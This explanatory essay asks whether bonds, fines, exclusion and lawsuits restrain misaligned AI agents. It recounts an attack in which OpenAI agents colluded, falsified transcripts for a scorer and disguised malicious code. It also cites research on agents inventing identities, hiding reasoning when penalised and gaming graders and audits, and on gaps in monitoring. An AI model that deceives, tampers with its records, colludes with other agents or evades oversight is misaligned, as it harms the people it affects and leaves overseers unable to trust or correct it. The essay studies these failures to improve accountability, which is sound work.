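The agents had also falsified parts of the transcripts. They believed an automated scorer would read their records, and some found a way to make a transcript show a different action from the one that took place. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but their search had missed some cases, including one by the agent that set up the board, and they could not rule out subtler ones. Signing the transcripts would have protected them from later changes, but not from false entries made at the time.

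Other gaps made the sequence of events less certain. The records covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated the times from nearby clues. In tests, the estimates were typically off by about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often accepted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change as something harmless. The investigators saw no specific sign that the model lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They could not question the model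 behind the other 95% or test how it responded to the same situations, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. This fits the concern that agents sharing a model will misbehave together, but it doesn't show that the model was the cause. The agents also had similar tasks, read the same messages and could see what the others were doing. Whatever the cause, a protocol that needed at least two thirds of these agents to be honest would have failed.

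## Whether penalties and exclusion restrain misaligned AI agents

Suppose the seven firms could prove every offence, and agent C has signed two conflicting approvals. The other firms hold both signatures, and C's bond is still on deposit. The theory behind slashing assumes an offender that breaks the rules for gain and would rather keep its bond. A misaligned AI agent, one that pursues a goal its developer and operator did not intend, may not fit that description.

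### What deterrence requires of an agent

If an offender keeps its gain b even when caught, a bond s deters it only when p·s > b, where p is the chance of punishment. This assumes that the offender values the bond, expects to be caught, persists long enough to lose the bond, and is the one who pays. An agent values its bond if the prospect of losing it changes what the agent does, whether or not the agent has feelings.

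Many AI agents may not value a bond. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, points out that agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or confinement could deter them. Money may matter to an agent only as a means to its goal. If C's goal is to copy itself to an outside server, and it needs to succeed only once, it may have no use for the bond afterwards. In the formula, b is then larger than any s the firms could ask for, so even certain punishment would not deter C.

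Developers could try to train agents to care about money or staying in operation, but Kolt warns that this could backfire. An agent that guards its own funds has a conflict of interest with the people it works for, and one that values its freedom has a reason to resist shutdown.

The p in the formula is also the agent's own estimate. A language model can learn of a penalty only from its training and the text it is given. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of simulated markets, therefore gives its agents a notice every round that states whether they are under review or penalised and how they can recover. Without such a notice, an agent may be unaware that a penalty exists. An agent will also ignore a penalty it has been told about if it believes that monitoring will miss its conduct.

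In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) compared 18 incidents involving AI agents with theories from criminology. They found nothing that matched classical deterrence, in which an offender anticipates a punishment. One model, Claude Mythos 5, was more candid when told nobody was observing it. It may have hidden less because it had less to fear, but Lemieux and Abouzeid consider the evidence ambiguous.

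An agent may also stop running before the penalty takes effect. Operators often start an instance, a single running copy of a model, for one task and shut it down when the task is done. Ethereum takes about 36 days to finish penalising a validator. That penalty would deter an instance that runs for an hour only if the instance cared about what happens to its successors, and nothing guarantees that it does.

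Copies raise a similar problem. Suppose C's operator runs 20 instances with the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. If the instances share a goal and the firms expel one, the other 19 will keep pursuing it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses whether a group of instances with separate tasks and memories is one actor or many. A court can settle that question by adopting a definition, but whether a penalty deters an agent depends on what the agent treats as a loss.

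Finally, C's operator has probably posted the bond. If so, C loses nothing when the firms confiscate it, unless C cares about its operator's money. In the incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid studied, the losses fell on developers, their partners and the victims, not on the agents.

### Deterrence, removal, repair and retraining

Accountability can be useful even when it does not deter. It can have four separate effects, and only one of them, deterrence, depends on the agent caring about the penalty.

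| Effect | What changes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The agent decides not to offend | An agent that meets all the conditions above |
| Removal | The agent loses its access | Exclusion before irreversible harm, and no way back |
| Pressure on the operator | The operator repairs, supervises or withdraws the agent | An operator that others can find, that can pay and that can change the agent |
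| Retraining | The developer makes similar conduct rarer in future | Accurate evidence and access to the model's weights |

A single penalty can have all four effects. When the firms slash C's bond, the operator loses money, C may fall below the minimum stake and drop out, and the developer receives a signed record of what went wrong. If the operator's agents behave better next month, that does not show that C or any other agent feared the penalty.

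The distinction also applies to the sanctions that researchers have proposed. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes penalties in an agent's reward signal, restrictions on what it can do, and exclusion from the network, all of which can escalate after repeated offences. These sanctions can work even on an agent that never thinks about punishment. A reward penalty retrains an agent that is still learning, while restrictions and exclusion remove some or all of an agent's access.

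Expelling one of 20 identical instances of a model leaves the other 19 in place. Retraining the model, however, can correct every instance that the developer restarts with the new weights, though it does not change copies that someone else has downloaded or that an agent has moved elsewhere.

### Removing an agent that does not care

Exclusion works on an indifferent agent only if it comes in time. Suppose C has a chance h of causing irreversible harm in any given hour, and the firms have a chance q of catching and excluding it at the end of that hour. The chance that the harm comes before the exclusion is

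h / (1 − (1 − h)(1 − q)).

If h is 1% and q is 20%, this is 0.01/0.208, or about 4.8%. If the firms have only a 2% chance of catching C each hour, it rises to 34%.

The calculation assumes that exclusion is permanent. If C can return under new names (whitewashing) and gets ten turns in total, the chance that it eventually causes the harm rises from 4.8% to 39%, even with the faster detection. Whitewashing therefore weakens exclusion even when the agent does not care about its reputation.

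An agent may also create the new names itself. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Some agents invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer's refusal prevented the harm without anyone excluding the agents.

Even immediate exclusion is too late when the harm takes a single step, such as releasing the hospital patient's file in the earlier example. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that kill switches and rollbacks may not work on agents that act at superhuman speed or take irreversible actions.

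When misconduct unfolds slowly, people have more time to respond, but they may not act. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI saw warning signs in the Hugging Face case in late May, did not escalate them, and resumed its evaluations after a partial fix. Seven weeks passed between the agents' first entry on their message board and the outage. OpenAI now requires its responders to pause any suspicious activity that they can't clear within 30 minutes.

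An operator can pause an agent on weak evidence, because an innocent agent loses little if it is stopped for half an hour, but permanent exclusion should require much stronger evidence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a measure between the two. Once someone has verified a breach, each of the agent's counterparties restricts its dealings with that agent in proportion to the breach, and lifts the restriction after the agent has put things right. This limits the damage whether or not the agent responds to disapproval, and *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that nobody knows whether it does.

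The firms must also exclude C from the right system. Removing C from the ledger stops it from voting on payments, but C may still hold the password to a bank account, and only someone who controls that account can revoke that access.

### What agents do when told about a fine

Experiments on how language models respond to the risk of punishment go back at least to 2023, when Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a stock trader. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) recounts that, under pressure from its manager to perform, the model made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid its reasoning from the manager. Strong prohibitions in its instructions made deception rarer but did not eliminate it.

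Okamoto and colleagues ran a larger experiment that varied the penalty. Twelve models, none among the strongest of late 2026, each acted as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company and had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A state regulation favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

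Some versions mentioned no fine. In others, the fine was $2,400 with an audit "unlikely", $4,800 with an audit "possible", or $7,200 with an audit "likely". The $2,400 fine could not outweigh the saving even if it were certain, while the $7,200 fine would outweigh it if the chance of being fined were above one in three. The researchers also varied the wording, stating the regulation as a command to use certified suppliers in one version and only reporting that the state had passed a regulation in another.

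They ran each combination 25 times. The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Report, no fine | Report, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |

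These models often obeyed less with a small fine than with none. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the command every time with no fine or a large one, but only about a third of the time with a small one. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of day-care centres, where a fine for late collection led more parents to arrive late, apparently because they treated it as a price. When the rule was a command, five of the twelve models still obeyed every time after the small fine was added, although one of the paper's summaries suggests that the effect was universal.

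In this experiment, the company would have paid the fine, and the assistant had instructions to keep costs down. The results therefore show that some models weigh a penalty on their operator when deciding how to act for it, but not that any model feared a loss of its own. The experiment also raised the size of the fine and the chance of an audit together, so it cannot separate their effects.

Other information affected compliance as much as the fine did. With the small fine, Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when it read that another company had been fined. A message about an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less when the prompt reported the rule as a fact and mentioned the small fine. Telling an agent plainly what it may not do can also help, even without a penalty. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an Anthropic test in which Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often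 when cues indicated that it lacked authorisation.

The fines changed conduct more than they encouraged concealment. Across all parts of the experiment, the models mentioned the regulation in 96% of their 6,743 violations and usually explained why they were overriding it. This figure somewhat overstates their openness, because most of the violations that mentioned the regulation came from conversations in which an employee was pressing the assistant to break the rule. In the basic trials, which varied only the wording and the fine, between 7% and 27% of each model's violations did not mention the regulation. The models also had little reason to hide anything, because the audit they were told about covered the company's purchases, not the assistant's reasoning.

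A more direct test penalizes the agent itself. In a public goods game, each player decides how many tokens to put into a fund that benefits everyone, and in some versions players can then pay to reduce the earnings of others. When people play, this punishment stage raises contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that the punishment stage slightly lowered the contributions of language-model agents, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens depending on model size. Agents that had been punished in one round were no more likely to punish others in the next. The tokens may have had no value for the models, which is the difficulty Kolt describes.

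### Penalties during training

A penalty in training works differently, because it changes the model's weights directly. If a kind of conduct lowers the score, training makes that conduct less likely, whether or not the model knows about the penalty or dislikes it.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested whether frequent or severe punishment works better. They trained small models to write answers that scored well with automated graders. The graders could not check facts, and the models learned to exploit this. With one grader, the models invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in their answers to 97 to 100% of test questions.

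The researchers then added random audits to the training of one model with 1.7 billion parameters. Better graders rescored each audited answer, which also received a fine if its original score had been far too high. The researchers varied the chance of an audit and the severity of the fine but kept their product constant, so simple deterrence theory would predict the same effect each time. To measure the effect, they had other models compare the model's answers from before and after this training.

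| Chance of audit | Relative severity of fine | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent audits with small fines helped, but rare audits with large fines barely did. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to training, in which a few enormous fines dominate the updates and make them erratic. The large fine might deter a person facing the same odds, but these models had no such foresight. We therefore cannot infer from this result how an agent that plans ahead would respond to a rare, severe penalty.

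They also tried auditing only the answers on which two graders disagreed by more than a set amount. About 3.7% more answers than expected then fell just below that threshold, which may be an early sign that the model was learning to avoid audits. The evidence is weak, since the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

A heavier penalty can also reduce the effort that goes into catching offenders. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model two agents in training. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides whether to check the answers. Suppose the solver gains Ω from a persuasive wrong answer, and an audited wrong answer scores D less than an audited right one. The solver is indifferent between the two when the auditor checks a share Ω/D of its answers. The auditor is indifferent between checking and not checking when the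 share of wrong answers is

(cost of an audit + cost of a false alarm) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

Suppose the auditor loses 1 for each audit, loses another 1 for each false alarm, and gains 9 for each catch. At the balance point, 20% of answers are wrong. If Ω is 1 and D is 5, the auditor checks 20% of all answers. Doubling D to 10 cuts auditing to 10% but leaves the share of wrong answers at 20%, because D does not appear in the second formula. To reduce misconduct at the balance point, the designer has to reduce the auditor's loss from auditing or increase its reward for a catch.

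Real training does not settle at this point, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting both agents' rewards throughout training. They tested this on two coding agents based on Qwen2.5-7B, one that writes programs and one that checks them. The adjustments reduced made-up content in the programs by up to 52% compared with the best alternatives they tested.

Penalties on a model's visible reasoning can have a worse result than these penalties on answers. Lemieux and Abouzeid report a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for "bad thoughts" during training. The models learned to hide their intentions and went on misbehaving. Anthropic likewise found that exposing a model's reasoning to grading in several training runs had "substantially damaged" the reasoning's usefulness for monitoring.

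This limits how developers can use evidence from an accountable system. If C's written reasoning exposed its plan to approve a forged invoice, the developer can safely penalise the approval but should keep the reasoning out of the score. Otherwise the next version may approve forged invoices without writing down why. Developers can also reward a better alternative. OpenAI now rewards models for stopping safely when they cannot complete a task by permitted means. Lemieux and Abouzeid see this change as useful because many of the incidents began when the permitted means failed.

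### The case for staked agent economies

Supporters of agent economies with stakes can accept most of these objections and still have a good argument. Even an agent that does not value money usually needs it to pay for computing power, data and other agents' services, so confiscating its funds can restrict what it does even if the threat does not deter it. A bond also works without a court, across borders and against an operator nobody can identify.

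*BE-CTDE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that uses stakes in this way. In its simulations, eight agents train one shared policy as they learn to cross a grid to their destinations without colliding. Three or five of the agents are disruptive and may block paths, occupy other agents' destinations or move back and forth. Their goal is to spoil the task, not to earn tokens.

Each training episode works as follows:

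1. Every agent stakes one token.
2. At regular intervals, the system compares the agent's actual move with the one that the shared policy recommended.
3. An agent whose moves deviate much more than average loses its stake. The others get theirs back with a small reward, and in some versions they share the lost stakes.
4. Agents with more tokens have more influence on the next update of the shared policy. An agent whose balance falls below a minimum loses its influence for good.

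Detection does not have to be perfect for penalties to drain an agent's balance. If the others share all the lost stakes, an agent gains at most half a token in an episode where it escapes detection and loses one token when it is caught. Its balance therefore shrinks on average whenever its chance of being caught is above one third. At 50%, it loses at least a quarter of a token per episode on average, so an agent that starts with ten tokens lasts at most 40 episodes on average.

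The theorem's conditions are hard to satisfy to the end because the system judges each agent against the group's average, which the disruptive agents raise. At most two of eight agents can lose their stakes in one episode, and no agent can lose its stake once only three remain.

| Share of test runs in which all honest agents arrived | Three of eight disruptive | Five of eight disruptive |
|---|---|---|
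| Ordinary planner without a defence | 0% | 0% |
| Detection without stakes | 96–97% | 90–95% |
| Detection with stakes | 100% | 94–100% |

The version with stakes did best at every density of obstacles, even when most agents were disruptive. But stakes explain only a small part of the improvement over the ordinary planner. The version without stakes recorded which agents had deviated but let them influence training as much as the others, and it succeeded in at least 90% of runs. Stakes added three to six percentage points, and Huang and colleagues did not repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance.

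The experiment tests whether an offender's influence can be reduced rather than whether it can be deterred, because the disruptive agents behaved the same way whatever they lost. The researchers do not establish when, or whether, any particular agent was excluded. An excluded agent also stays on the grid and can keep blocking the others. An AI agent that had lost its stake in a marketplace but kept its access to a company's computers could likewise keep causing disruption.

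Broader proposals combine stakes with other institutions. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes an economy in which enforcement agents collect records of misconduct, a rule-making body updates the rules for everyone, and the system then slashes the offender's stake and suspends its payments. AgentCity, designed by Ruan and Zhang, can also freeze suspicious work automatically before anyone decides who is at fault. These measures suit an indifferent agent better than a fine does because they cut off its resources and halt its work.

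Ruan illustrates the proposal with a worked example of cross-border payments rather than a trial. Ruan also works for the foundation that promotes the token the system would use. The proposal also needs reliable verdicts on conduct that no pair of signatures can prove.

### Penalties on operators

An established company meets the conditions for deterrence much better than its AI agents do. It values money, can expect an investigation, will usually still exist when the case ends, and pays the penalty itself. It can also retrain the model, restrict its access or switch it off. AgentCity already directs sanctions to a human owner, and *Law at the Speed of AI* attributes their effects to a legal person. Lemieux and Abouzeid assign most responsibility for prevention to developers and none to the AI system, because it controls none of the conditions that produced its conduct.

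California is testing this approach in court. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance under state law, and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

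OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It said that since the attack it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. The court has not yet ruled on the state's claims.

The suit avoids several problems that would defeat a penalty on the agents. The question is whether OpenAI took adequate precautions, so Bonta does not have to show which of about 700 instances did what, or whether any of them understood that it was doing wrong. It also does not matter that OpenAI has since deactivated the model behind most of the attack, because the company still exists.

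However, a lawsuit is far too slow to remove a dangerous agent. The state filed this one almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The suit's value depends on how it influences what OpenAI and other developers do in future. Any improvement will be hard to attribute to it, because OpenAI had begun to change its safeguards before the suit and had other reasons to do so, including its reputation and its customers' trust.

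Penalties can encourage companies, as well as models, to conceal problems. The company usually holds the logs, and each incident it finds may add to its liability. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegations that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two cases it did report. With even lower coverage, a company would have found fewer problems to disclose.

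Reporting duties with their own penalties could counteract this. California already requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, and nearly all the incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid examined appear to fall outside that definition.

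Some operators are also hard to hold responsible. They may be anonymous, live in another country or have no money, and one who deliberately built a harmful agent will not want to repair it. A bond is most useful in these cases, because the other participants can insist on it before they deal with the agent. If the operator posts the bond from its own funds, confiscation puts pressure on even an anonymous operator. If somebody else insures the whole bond, that pressure disappears unless the insurer charges careless operators more.

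A lawsuit can recover more than the amount of a bond, but not more than the operator owns. Suppose a company worth $5 billion runs agents that have a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. If money is its only motive, it will not spend more than $50 million a year on prevention, and raising the fine above $5 billion would not change that.
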